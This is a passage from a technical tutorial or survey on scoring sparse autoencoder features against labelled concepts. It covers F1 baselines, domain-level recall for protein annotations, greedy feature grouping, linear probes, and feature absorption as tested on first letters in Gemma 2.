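If a feature fires at random on a share $s$ of all examples, its F1 is about $2sp/(s+p)$, where $p$ is the share of examples that contain the concept. This grows with $s$ and reaches $2p/(1+p)$ when $s = 1$. That maximum is a sensible baseline because no feature that fires independently of the concept will beat it on average. Haque and colleagues counted a feature as a match if its F1 beat the baseline by at least 0.2 at any of the thresholds they tried.

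Their concepts included the gene segment, from IGHJ1 to IGHJ6, that an antibody's heavy chain comes from. IGHJ1 is rare in their data, so a feature needed an F1 of only 0.244 to match it, while the threshold for IGHJ4, which is common, was 0.713. The best feature for IGHJ1 passed with a score of 0.366, but the best for IGHJ5 scored 0.486 and missed its threshold of 0.598. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both and accepted at least three features for IGHJ4, only one of which reached 0.713.

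Haque and colleagues admit that the margin of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary, and it has odd effects for very common and very rare concepts. Once a concept's prevalence exceeds two thirds, the threshold is above 1 and no feature can pass. For very rare concepts, the baseline is close to zero, so the rule becomes a flat cut-off of 0.2 and the original problem returns. The rule gives the following results for the feature with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05:

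| Prevalence | F1 | Always-yes score | F1 needed | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.20 | No |

Unlike a flat cut-off, the rule stops useless features from matching common concepts. With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, a feature that is always on would match any concept present in more than a third of the examples.

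### When the annotation covers more than the feature

Expert annotations often mark a large region, while an SAE feature responds to a small part of it. Simon and Zou encountered this in Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations reviewed by curators. Some of these annotations mark domains, which are sections of a protein that each fold or work as a unit. The annotation for the tyrosine recombinase domain covers every amino acid in the domain, and there can be hundreds.

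Feature 7653 in their SAE fires on two particular positions in the domain. In all 45 test examples, it fired on both positions and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect. But its recall was 0.011 because it fired on so few of the amino acids in each domain, which gives an F1 of about 0.02.

Simon and Zou's remedy is to count precision and recall in different units:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{amino acids where the feature fires correctly}}{\text{amino acids where it fires}}$$

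$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correct firing}}{\text{all domains}}$$

F1 then combines precision and recall as usual. Feature 7653 fires in all 45 domains, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

In *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that predicts how proteins fold, most labelled features detect a family or domain by firing on a few amino acids in each member. Without the correction, most of these features would fail on recall, although they identify the domain reliably.

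However, with domain-level recall, a feature that fires on only two positions in a domain can get the same score and name as one that fires along the whole domain. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" correctly identifies the proteins that activate feature 7653, but only vaguely describes what the feature detects in them. Reporting ordinary recall next to domain-level recall would fix this with little extra work. For example, an ordinary recall of 0.011 and a domain-level recall of 1.0 would show that a feature marks a small spot in every domain.

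Mixing the units can also make precision misleading. Suppose a feature fires on 100 amino acids in each of 20 annotated domains, and on a single amino acid in each of 200 unrelated proteins. Its precision is 2,000/2,200, or 0.91, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.95. But if a researcher used the feature to find proteins with the domain, ten out of every eleven it identified would lack the domain, unless a higher threshold removed the isolated firings.

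A feature can also easily hit a long domain by chance. One that fires at random on 1 per cent of amino acids has an 87 per cent chance of hitting a 200-amino-acid domain at least once. If the concept is rare, low precision keeps the feature's F1 low, but if the concept covers 30 per cent of all amino acids, the feature scores about 0.45, just below a usual cut-off of 0.5. With ordinary recall, it would score 0.02.

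One way to measure this leniency is to run the same procedure on deliberately wrong labels. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which uses the domain-level score on a protein-structure model, circularly shifts the labels so that they no longer line up with the right amino acids. It then repeats the search for the best feature and subtracts the resulting F1 from the F1 for the real labels. Both searches use the same lenient recall and pick the best of many features, so the difference is a fairer measure of the match.

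Annotations can be coarser still and apply to a whole protein. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) includes baselines that count a protein as active if the feature exceeds a threshold at any of its amino acids. Such a score tests whether the feature fires on the protein but ignores where. The antibody genes show what this can miss. Haque and colleagues averaged each feature over the sequence before scoring it, then looked at where the three best features for IGHJ4 fired. Two fired at positions where all the human IGHJ genes have the same amino acid, and only the third fired on an amino acid unique to IGHJ4. The first two seem to depend on the preceding sequence, so they can still predict the gene, but "IGHJ4" describes them only loosely because the amino acid each one marks is shared by all the human IGHJ genes.

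### Combining features that share a concept

So far each concept has had to match a single feature. If an SAE has one feature for professional baseball and another for amateur baseball, neither can have high recall for "baseball", even if each detects its own kind of baseball accurately. Klotz and colleagues therefore match a concept to a small group of features and count the concept as present when any of them fires.

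Taking the features with the highest individual scores doesn't work well, since they may all cover the same examples. Trying every possible group is impractical. Klotz and colleagues instead build the group one feature at a time, looking at each step for the feature that best covers what remains. They call the procedure Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It takes the annotations $y$, the yes-or-no firings $z_l$ of every feature $l$, and a maximum group size $k$, and runs as follows:

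1. Set the remainder $\rho$ equal to $y$. It marks the positive examples that the group doesn't yet cover.
2. Set the group's prediction $\hat{y}$ to "no" on every example.
3. Start with an empty group $S$.
4. Repeat the next five steps up to $k$ times.
5. Find the feature $l^*$ whose firings agree best with $\rho$, according to a score called $F_\beta$.
6. Remove from $\rho$ every example on which $l^*$ fires.
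7. Change $\hat{y}$ to "yes" wherever $l^*$ fires.
8. Compute the F1 of the new $\hat{y}$ against the full annotations $y$. If it is no higher than before, stop.
9. Otherwise add $l^*$ to $S$ and continue.
10. Return $S$.

In step 5, examples that the group already covers count as negatives. A feature that only repeats an earlier one therefore scores near zero, and the search moves to the part of the concept that the group doesn't yet cover.

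The score in step 5 is a version of F1 in which $\beta$ sets the importance of recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is F1. Klotz and colleagues use $\beta = 0.5$, which gives a miss a quarter of the weight of a false alarm. Step 7 only adds firings, so later features can make up for a miss, but nothing can undo a false alarm.

A toy example shows the difference. As before, 40 of 1,000 posts are about baseball, 22 about the professional game and 18 about amateur play. The SAE has four relevant features.

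| Feature | Baseball posts it fires on | False alarms | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 22 professional | 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Professional, near-copy | 20 of the same 22 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Amateur | 16 of the 18 amateur | 1 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Bat-and-ball games | all 40 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the algorithm first picks the professional feature, and the group's F1 is 0.70. The 18 amateur posts remain. The near-copy fires on none of them and scores zero. The bat-and-ball feature covers all 18 but also fires on 52 other posts, so it scores 0.30. The amateur feature scores 0.93 and joins the group. Together the two features catch 38 of the 40 posts with two false positives, for an F1 of 0.95.

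Two posts remain, and only the bat-and-ball feature fires on them. Adding it would catch both but cause 30 more false alarms, lowering the F1 to 0.71, so the algorithm stops and returns the professional and amateur features.

With $\beta = 1$, the algorithm picks the bat-and-ball feature in the first round. This feature covers every baseball post, so no other feature can add anything, and the algorithm stops at an F1 of 0.73. Taking the two features with the highest $F_{0.5}$ would give an even lower F1 of 0.69, because it would select the professional feature and its near-copy.

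Klotz and colleagues saw the same behaviour across 312 attributes of birds in photographs. Selection with $\beta = 1$ started with a high score but stalled early, while lower values of $\beta$ needed more features and generally reached higher final scores. When they allowed up to 20 features, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They suggest that the SAE hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many. They set the default limit to three features because further ones added little.

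They also compared FBMP with taking the top $k$ features by F1. For one type of SAE on photographs of everyday scenes, the top-ten groups scored 0.08 with 256 features in the SAE and 0.16 with 2,048, while FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40. (They subtracted an untrained SAE's score from each figure, because larger SAEs match more attributes by chance.) Part of this gap arises because the simpler method always used ten features, whether or not they helped, whereas FBMP could stop after one.

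FBMP uses only whether a feature fires, so Klotz and colleagues tried a related algorithm that also uses how strongly it fires. This algorithm did about as well as FBMP on everyday objects when the SAE was small or medium-sized, but it barely beat an untrained SAE on the bird attributes.

The rule that any one feature is enough works for a concept that the SAE has split into alternatives. It also works for feature absorption, where a general feature doesn't fire on some of its examples and a more specific one fires instead. It doesn't work for a concept that requires two things at once. Klotz and colleagues give "striped belly" as an example of splitting, with one feature for stripes and one for the belly region. But a group containing both would fire on a bird with striped wings and on a bird with a plain belly. Detecting the attribute from those two features would mean requiring both to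 fire, and FBMP has no step for this.

### Correct firings that count as false alarms

All of these scores treat a missing annotation as evidence that the concept is absent, though often the concept is present and nobody recorded it. For example, suppose a topic appears in 125 of 10,000 posts, and users tagged only 100 of those 125. A perfect feature for the topic fires on all 125, but the 25 untagged posts count as false alarms. Its plain F1 is 0.89. With a reference prevalence of 0.001, its calibrated F1 is 0.44, because the heavy weight on false alarms also applies to those 25 correct firings. A higher threshold can raise the score only if the topic is less prominent in the 25 untagged posts than in the tagged ones.

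Simon and Zou found cases like this among their protein features. Feature 939 fires on a single amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so the activation was almost certainly correct. They found a similar missing annotation with feature 436, which fires on a domain called peptidase S1.

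A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why the Nudix protein had no annotation and whether a standard search for similar sequences would have supplied one. If so, the feature adds little to existing tools for finding missing labels, but the score still wrongly counted its firing as an error.

Not every false alarm should be excused this way. For the attribute "striped breast", Klotz and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the matching features and found visibly striped birds with the wrong annotation. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four images also lacked the annotation, but correctly so, because the birds were orange underneath. The features had responded to the colour and not its location. Both cases count as false alarms in the score, so telling them apart requires looking at the images.

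Researchers can check on a larger scale where a more complete set of labels exists. Swiss-Prot records local protein shapes, such as helices, only for regions that curators have covered. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* therefore scores the same activations against labels from DSSP, a program that assigns a local shape to every amino acid from the protein's three-dimensional structure. The paper does this separately with structures from AlphaFold and with structures predicted by Boltz-1, the model under study. If the DSSP scores differ from the Swiss-Prot scores only because the two models predict different shapes for a protein, switching to Boltz-1's structures should change the result substantially.

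## How linear probes are trained and used to pick features

The alternative to F1 scoring is to train a linear probe. Which features it picks depends partly on how researchers train it.

### Training the probe

A probe is trained on activations from one layer, with one vector and one yes-or-no label per example. A text produces a vector for each token, so researchers either choose one token's vector or pool several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 text classification datasets and used the last token, because its activation can draw on everything before it. They also compared layers of Gemma 2 9B and chose layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. A probe meant for picking features has to use the same layer as the SAE.

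Training looks for the weights $w$ and bias $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[-y_n \log p_n - (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big] + \lambda R(w)$$

where $y_n$ is the label of example $n$ and $p_n$ is the probe's probability for it. The sum is the logistic loss. On a post about baseball, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. The second term penalises large weights. An L2 penalty has $R(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, and an L1 penalty has $R(w) = \sum_j |w_j|$.

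Without a penalty, the probe would often fit noise. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, and Kantamneni and colleagues had at most 1,024 training examples per dataset. With more entries than examples, some linear classifier will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. L1 and L2 penalties both shrink the weights, but L2 spreads weight over inputs that carry the same information, while L1 sets many weights to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues used L2 for probes on activations and L1 for probes on SAE features, where they expected only a few inputs to matter.

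They chose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ from ten values between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$ by testing each on validation data. When they had more than 128 examples, they set aside 20 per cent for validation. With 13 to 128, they split the data into six parts and used each part once as the validation set.

For a rare concept, researchers often give each positive example extra weight in the loss. If 1 per cent of posts are about baseball, counting each of them 99 times balances the two classes. In the ideal case, this adds $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to the log-odds of every post and leaves the probe's direction unchanged, so it has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. Class weighting therefore tends to change F1 a lot and AUROC little. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used synthetic concepts as rare as one example in 2,000. They corrected the loss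 for the imbalance and tuned the thresholds on validation data.

### The difference in means

The simplest probe needs no optimisation. We average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those of the examples without it, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

An example counts as positive if it falls on the concept's side of the midpoint between the two averages. With balanced classes, this is the best possible classifier if both classes are normally distributed in round clouds of the same size. If both clouds are stretched in the same way, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

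As the L2 penalty $\lambda$ grows, the logistic probe's direction approaches the difference in means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the probe fit the training data more closely.

The dot product of a feature's encoder direction with the difference-of-means probe, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, is the difference in that feature's average value between the two classes, measured before the SAE sets low values to zero. Comparing encoder directions with this probe is therefore nearly the same as ranking features by their difference in mean activation.

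### Matching a feature's direction to the probe's

One way to get from a probe to a feature is to compare directions. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones:

$$\cos(w, e_i) = \frac{w \cdot e_i}{\|w\| \, \|e_i\|}$$

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for each of the 26 possible first letters of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they picked the sparse autoencoder feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. One or two features per letter were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

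The search can use decoder directions instead, and the results can differ. Chanin and colleagues analyse an idealised SAE that has a general feature for a concept along direction $f_1$ ("starts with S") and a specific feature for one along $f_2$ (the word "short"). The two directions are perpendicular. Under full absorption, where the general feature is silent whenever the specific one fires, the directions are as follows:

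| | Encoder direction | Cosine with $f_1$ | Decoder direction | Cosine with $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1 - f_2$ | 0.71 | $f_1$ | 1 |
| "Short" | $f_2$ | 0 | $f_2 + f_1$ | 0.71 |

If the probe points along $f_1$, both searches rank the general feature first. But the decoder search also scores the "short" feature highly, because that feature adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction without detecting it in general. This is useful for finding every feature that carries the concept, but not for finding a detector.

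Cosine similarity also ignores how strongly a feature fires. In a real SAE, the "short" feature's similarity to the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on the token "short", it fired at about five times the main feature's strength, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) compare the outputs of the probe and the features instead of their directions. They compute the probe's probability on each example and pick the feature whose exponentiated activation has the highest correlation with it. This accounts for when the feature fires as well as its direction, but the result depends on the examples used.

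### Fitting a separate probe to each feature

Another option is to keep the feature with the lowest one-input classifier loss (described earlier), which needs no probe on the activations. Each classifier has only a weight and a bias, so fitting one per feature takes little compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this for 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, to check whether SAEs had features for concepts that a good SAE should find. They acknowledge that the test makes strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for the model to have.

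The lowest loss is hard to interpret without a baseline. A classifier that always outputs a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, which *SPARC* uses as the chance level for balanced labels. For a rare concept, a classifier that ignores its input can do much better by always outputting the prevalence. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore divide by the loss $L_0$ of a classifier that has only a bias:

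$$R = 1 - \frac{L}{L_0}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 40 of them about baseball, $L_0$ is 0.168. Feature A has a loss of 0.079, which gives an $R$ of 0.53. $R$ is 0.17 for the broad feature B and 0.20 for the narrow feature C. B's loss of 0.139 is only a small improvement on ignoring the feature, even though it is far below 0.693.

The sign of the weight also needs checking, because a feature that fires when the concept is absent can have a low loss. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the single best feature for recognising male historical figures fires on references to women. Such a feature helps to predict whether a figure is male, but "male" would be the wrong label for it, and its F1 score for that concept would be near zero.

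### Sparse probes over several features

Training a sparse probe takes two steps: choosing $k$ features, then fitting a classifier to them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, chooses the features with the largest difference in mean activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that this rule does about as well as more complex ones. *SAEBench* averages each feature's activation over a text's tokens, fits logistic regressions with 1, 2 and 5 features to 4,000 examples, and measures accuracy on another 1,000.

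A probe's weights can also be used to choose features. Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 probe on all the features of an SAE, kept the $k$ features with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those. With $k = 1$, the results were nearly identical to those from comparing encoder directions with a probe. They suggest that when one feature clearly matches a concept, any reasonable method will find it. The methods are more likely to disagree when no feature matches well.

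Increasing $k$ can reveal that an SAE has split a concept across several features. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Going from one feature to two raised the probe's F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. They count a feature as part of a split if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

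Feature selection has to be part of the cross-validation. If a researcher chooses features on all the data and then cross-validates only the classifier, the validation examples have influenced the choice, and the score will be too high. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by repeating the selection in each of five folds. It ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature fires reduces uncertainty about the label.

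### Using the probe's own direction

The remaining option is to use the probe itself as the detector instead of the features. Researchers can investigate what it detects the same way they would for a feature, by running it over a large collection of text and reading the passages that score highest.

The drawback is that the probe gives one direction for whatever the annotations have in common, so it would not show, for instance, that the model represents capital and lowercase "L" separately. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that SAE features have an advantage here, because a probe built from them can separate several independent properties that help to predict a label, and many of those features already have descriptions on Neuronpedia.

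### Why a probe sets a limit for a single feature

The two families of methods are closer than they look. In a standard SAE, feature $i$ exceeds a threshold $t$ when

$$e_i \cdot x + b_i > t$$

and a probe predicts the concept when

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

The two rules are identical when $w = e_i$ and $b = b_i - t$. A thresholded feature is therefore a linear classifier, but its direction comes from training the SAE to reconstruct activations, not from the labels.

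Since every thresholded feature is a linear classifier, the best linear classifier on the training data must do at least as well as the best feature on F1, accuracy or any other measure of yes-or-no predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore propose supervised probes as an upper bound for judging SAE features. A trained probe can fall slightly short of the best linear classifier because its training minimises penalised logistic loss, not F1. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

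The limit doesn't apply to held-out data. A probe fits thousands of weights to the labels, so it can learn their errors, whereas a feature's direction is fixed before the labels are used. Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible example in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On held-out sentences where the vote and the label differed, a single feature that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a logistic probe did. Over all the held-out sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

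### When a feature can exceed the limit

The argument assumes that the feature and the probe both use a single activation and that the feature fires above a fixed threshold. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ features with the highest values fire. A feature with a value of 3 may therefore fire on one input and not on another, depending on the other features' values. Its firing no longer follows a linear rule, so it could in principle be more accurate than every linear classifier. Gao and colleagues avoid this complication by fitting their one-input probes to the values before TopK.

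*SPARC* fits its probes to the values after TopK. Its SAEs take activations from several image and text models, add up each feature's values across the models, and keep the $k$ features with the largest totals. Whether a feature fires for an image model can therefore depend on the image's caption, which is not an input to a probe on that model's activations.

Pooling over tokens also breaks the assumption. Suppose a feature's value before the zero cut-off is 3 on one token of a post and −1 on the other nine. The average is −0.6, so a probe with the same direction and bias, applied to the average activation, would predict "no". But the SAE sets negative values to zero before averaging, so the mean strength is 0.3 and the feature counts as present. A fair comparison would also apply the probe to each token before pooling.

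Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much this can matter. When all the methods used only the last token, probes on SAE features won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent. They then trained a probe on activations that could also draw on every token:

$$\sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

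The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ scores the tokens. When this probe was added to the alternatives, the SAE share fell to 8.7 per cent. Much of the features' apparent advantage had come from the extra tokens.

Even at a single position, a sum of several features' responses can separate examples that no straight boundary can, because each feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, which makes its response nonlinear.

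### Two near-duplicate features

F1 is computed for each feature separately, whereas a feature's weight in a probe depends on the other inputs. This difference matters most when two features carry almost the same information.

Suppose A, the accurate baseball feature from before, has a near-copy. The copy fires on 30 of the 32 baseball posts that A fires on, and it has the same 18 false alarms. Both features have a strength of 1 when they fire. The table below gives their F1 scores and their weights in logistic probes with $\lambda = 1$.

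| | F1 | Weight as the only input (L1) | Weight with both as inputs (L1) | Weight with both as inputs (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.71 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Near-copy | 0.68 | 4.9 | 0 | 1.6 |

Feature A and its copy both score well on F1 for baseball. The L1 probe keeps A and drops the copy, because the copy adds too little information to offset the penalty on its weight. The L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight, so splitting the weight between the two features reduces the penalty, and the L2 probe uses both.

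The copy can still be related to baseball even though its weight is zero, because a zero weight means only that the probe can do without it. Someone who wants a short list of features for a detector may be glad to lose the copy, but anyone trying to label every baseball feature, or switch them all off, would miss one. The result is also fragile, since the probe might keep the copy and drop A if a few posts were different.

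Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, guard against such instability. They look for features that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil comments at council meetings. They first put all features on a common scale, because a feature that fires at twice the strength needs only half the weight and so gets half the L1 penalty. They then preselect sets of 16 to 256 features by difference in means and fit an L1 probe to each set. Finally, they rank features by their median position across the fits, so that a feature that does well in only one fit doesn't reach the top.

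A feature can also have a large weight without representing the concept. Suppose A's 18 false alarms are all posts about cricket, and a cricket feature fires on exactly those posts. The cricket feature's F1 for baseball is zero, but a probe with both features as inputs will give it a large negative weight, because subtracting it removes A's false alarms. Feldman and colleagues rank features by absolute weight, which would put the cricket feature near the top. They also read the features' descriptions and choose the final ones by hand, which should catch a case this obvious.

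### Why the weights need not point along the concept

The same kind of cancellation affects probes on activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier's weights describe how to extract a signal from the data, and this can differ from how the signal appears in the data.

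Suppose an activation has two entries. Baseball adds $(1, 0)$, and a formal tone, which has nothing to do with baseball, adds $(1, 1)$ in an amount that varies from post to post. If $s$ is the amount of baseball and $d$ the amount of formality, then

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The first entry alone is a poor detector of baseball because formality also raises it. Subtracting the second entry leaves exactly $s$, so the ideal weights are $(1, -1)$. The two weights are equal in size, although baseball affects only the first entry. The angle between the weights and baseball's direction is 45 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.71.

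This can make a search by decoder direction pick the wrong feature. An unrelated feature whose decoder direction is $(0, -1)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe, the same as a perfect baseball feature. Encoder directions match the probe better, because the encoder of a good baseball feature also has to cancel formality and so should point along $(1, -1)$.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern, which describes how the activation changes with the probe's output:

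$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, $a$ is $(1, 0)$, baseball's own direction. For a probe trained by least squares instead of logistic loss, $\Sigma w$ is always proportional to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so the correction gives the same direction as the difference in means.

The difference in means can pick up properties other than the concept. If baseball posts are also more formal by 0.5 on average, the difference in means becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$. It includes some of the formality because it describes how the average baseball post differs from other posts. The weights $(1, -1)$ describe how to recognise a baseball post, and they still isolate baseball.

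The two directions may differ little in practice. For each of 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues took pairs of examples that differ only in that concept, and compared the concept's difference vector with the weights of a classifier trained on the same pairs. In models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, each classifier's weights aligned well with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others. These matched pairs are a favourable case, though, because many more properties vary along with the concept in ordinary annotated data.

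### Correlated cues

If another property reliably accompanies the concept in the training data, a probe can lower its loss by relying on that property, and nothing in training discourages this. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Because the researchers used activations from the last token, this difference was easy to detect. When they ran an ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, its scores were also highest on punctuation.

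A feature that tracks a correlated cue instead of the concept can also get a high F1 score, but a probe can combine the cue and the concept in a single direction. For one of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues deliberately start with a probe that has learned both a person's gender and their profession. The probe's weights don't show which part relates to gender and which to profession. A researcher looking through a list of features might at least notice one for gender among those for professions.

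Testing a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset can't show whether it relies on a spurious cue, because those examples contain the cue too. It is safer to remove the cue beforehand or to test on data without it. Karvonen and colleagues cut the first 150 characters of each file in their programming-language tasks, since many files open with a licence notice. They call this crude, and it works only for cues that someone has thought of.

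## Tests where the right answer is known by construction

When a feature disagrees with an annotation, the annotation may be wrong. Researchers can rule this out by choosing concepts they can label without error using a rule, such as directions they put into artificial data, the first letter of a word, or the square a chess piece stands on.

### Four known concepts

Chanin and colleagues started with four concepts, each assigned one of four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. They made each activation by adding up the directions of the concepts that were present. One concept was present in 25 per cent of activations and the other three in 5 per cent each. They then trained an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, each feature matched one concept perfectly.

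Next, they let one of the rare concepts occur only together with the common one, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The rare concept was still present 5 per cent of the time. After training on this data, the common concept's feature no longer fired when the rare concept was present. The rare concept's feature fired instead and added both directions to the reconstruction.

In this simplest form of feature absorption, the common concept's feature now missed a fifth of the concept's examples. It had no false alarms, so its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.80 and its F1 was 0.89. A linear probe could still detect the concept without error, because the concept's direction was present in the activations for all of its examples.

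The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this with the idealised SAE described earlier, where $f_1$ is the general concept's direction and $f_2$ the specific one's. If $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the encoder directions are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the decoder directions are $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both concepts are present, the general feature fires at strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at strength 1, so the reconstruction is

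$$(1-\delta)\, f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact whatever the value of $\delta$. But an L1 penalty charges for the total strength of the features, which on average is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

In the example, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, so training favours full absorption. The proof compares only SAEs of this one form, and it lets the specific feature's decoder direction grow longer. If that length is fixed at 1, as in many SAEs, the total strength when both concepts are present falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, so training still favours absorption.

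Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general concept vary in strength, the feature for that concept fired at 1.00 when the concept appeared alone at full strength, but at 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. If the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, the feature did not fire. The weak firing would count as a hit with a threshold of zero but as a miss with a threshold at half the feature's maximum. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time.

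Removing the L1 penalty doesn't help. A BatchTopK SAE, which instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, showed the same pattern in a similar test with 12 concepts. This happens because covering two concepts with one feature frees an activation for another feature.

### First letters in a real model

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept with exact labels that the model could reliably identify. They chose the first letter of a token, which Gemma 2 2B reliably gives when the prompt contains a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They trained the first-letter probes described earlier on activations at the token to be spelled, using 80 per cent of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the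 Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues used every SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 features for this model's main layer outputs.

No SAE's features matched the probes' F1. A poor choice of features is unlikely to explain the gap, because cosine similarity and one-feature probes agreed closely, as noted earlier.

The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of features active at once. SAEs with a low L0 had features with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 had the reverse. Average F1 across letters was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But F1 for the rare letter Z was highest at the lowest L0, so no single setting suits every concept.

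One SAE in layer 3 shows how a label that looks good can fail. Its feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead. The strongest activations of feature 1085 are all on variants of that word, so nobody reading them would label it "starts with S".

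Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on feature 1085 for the letter. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the output. Removing feature 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other feature's effect was well below 0.5.

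The effect might have come from other information about the word "short". To check this, they removed only the part of feature 1085 that lies along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the test. Zeroing the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect, so in this case the model was getting the letter from the "starts with S" component of a feature for one word.

### Telling a split from an absorption

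Feature splitting, such as having separate features for capital and lowercase "L", is less harmful than absorption because the parts are easy to find and each has a clear meaning. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one.

Sparse probes can distinguish feature splitting from absorption. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with a certain letter and the main feature fires on 800 of them with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.89. If a second feature covers 150 of the remaining tokens, the pair reaches 0.97. If the second feature covers only four tokens, all spellings of one word, F1 rises by less than 0.003. Absorption therefore causes very little of the jump in F1 that reveals a split, because each absorbing feature covers so few tokens.

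For the letter N, for instance, each added feature raised F1 by less than 0.01, so Chanin and colleagues counted no split. They report that any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.05 would have worked about as well. Splits were more common in SAEs with a low L0. Using two or three features together can make up for a split, but not for the gaps left by dozens of absorbed words.

### How much absorption there is

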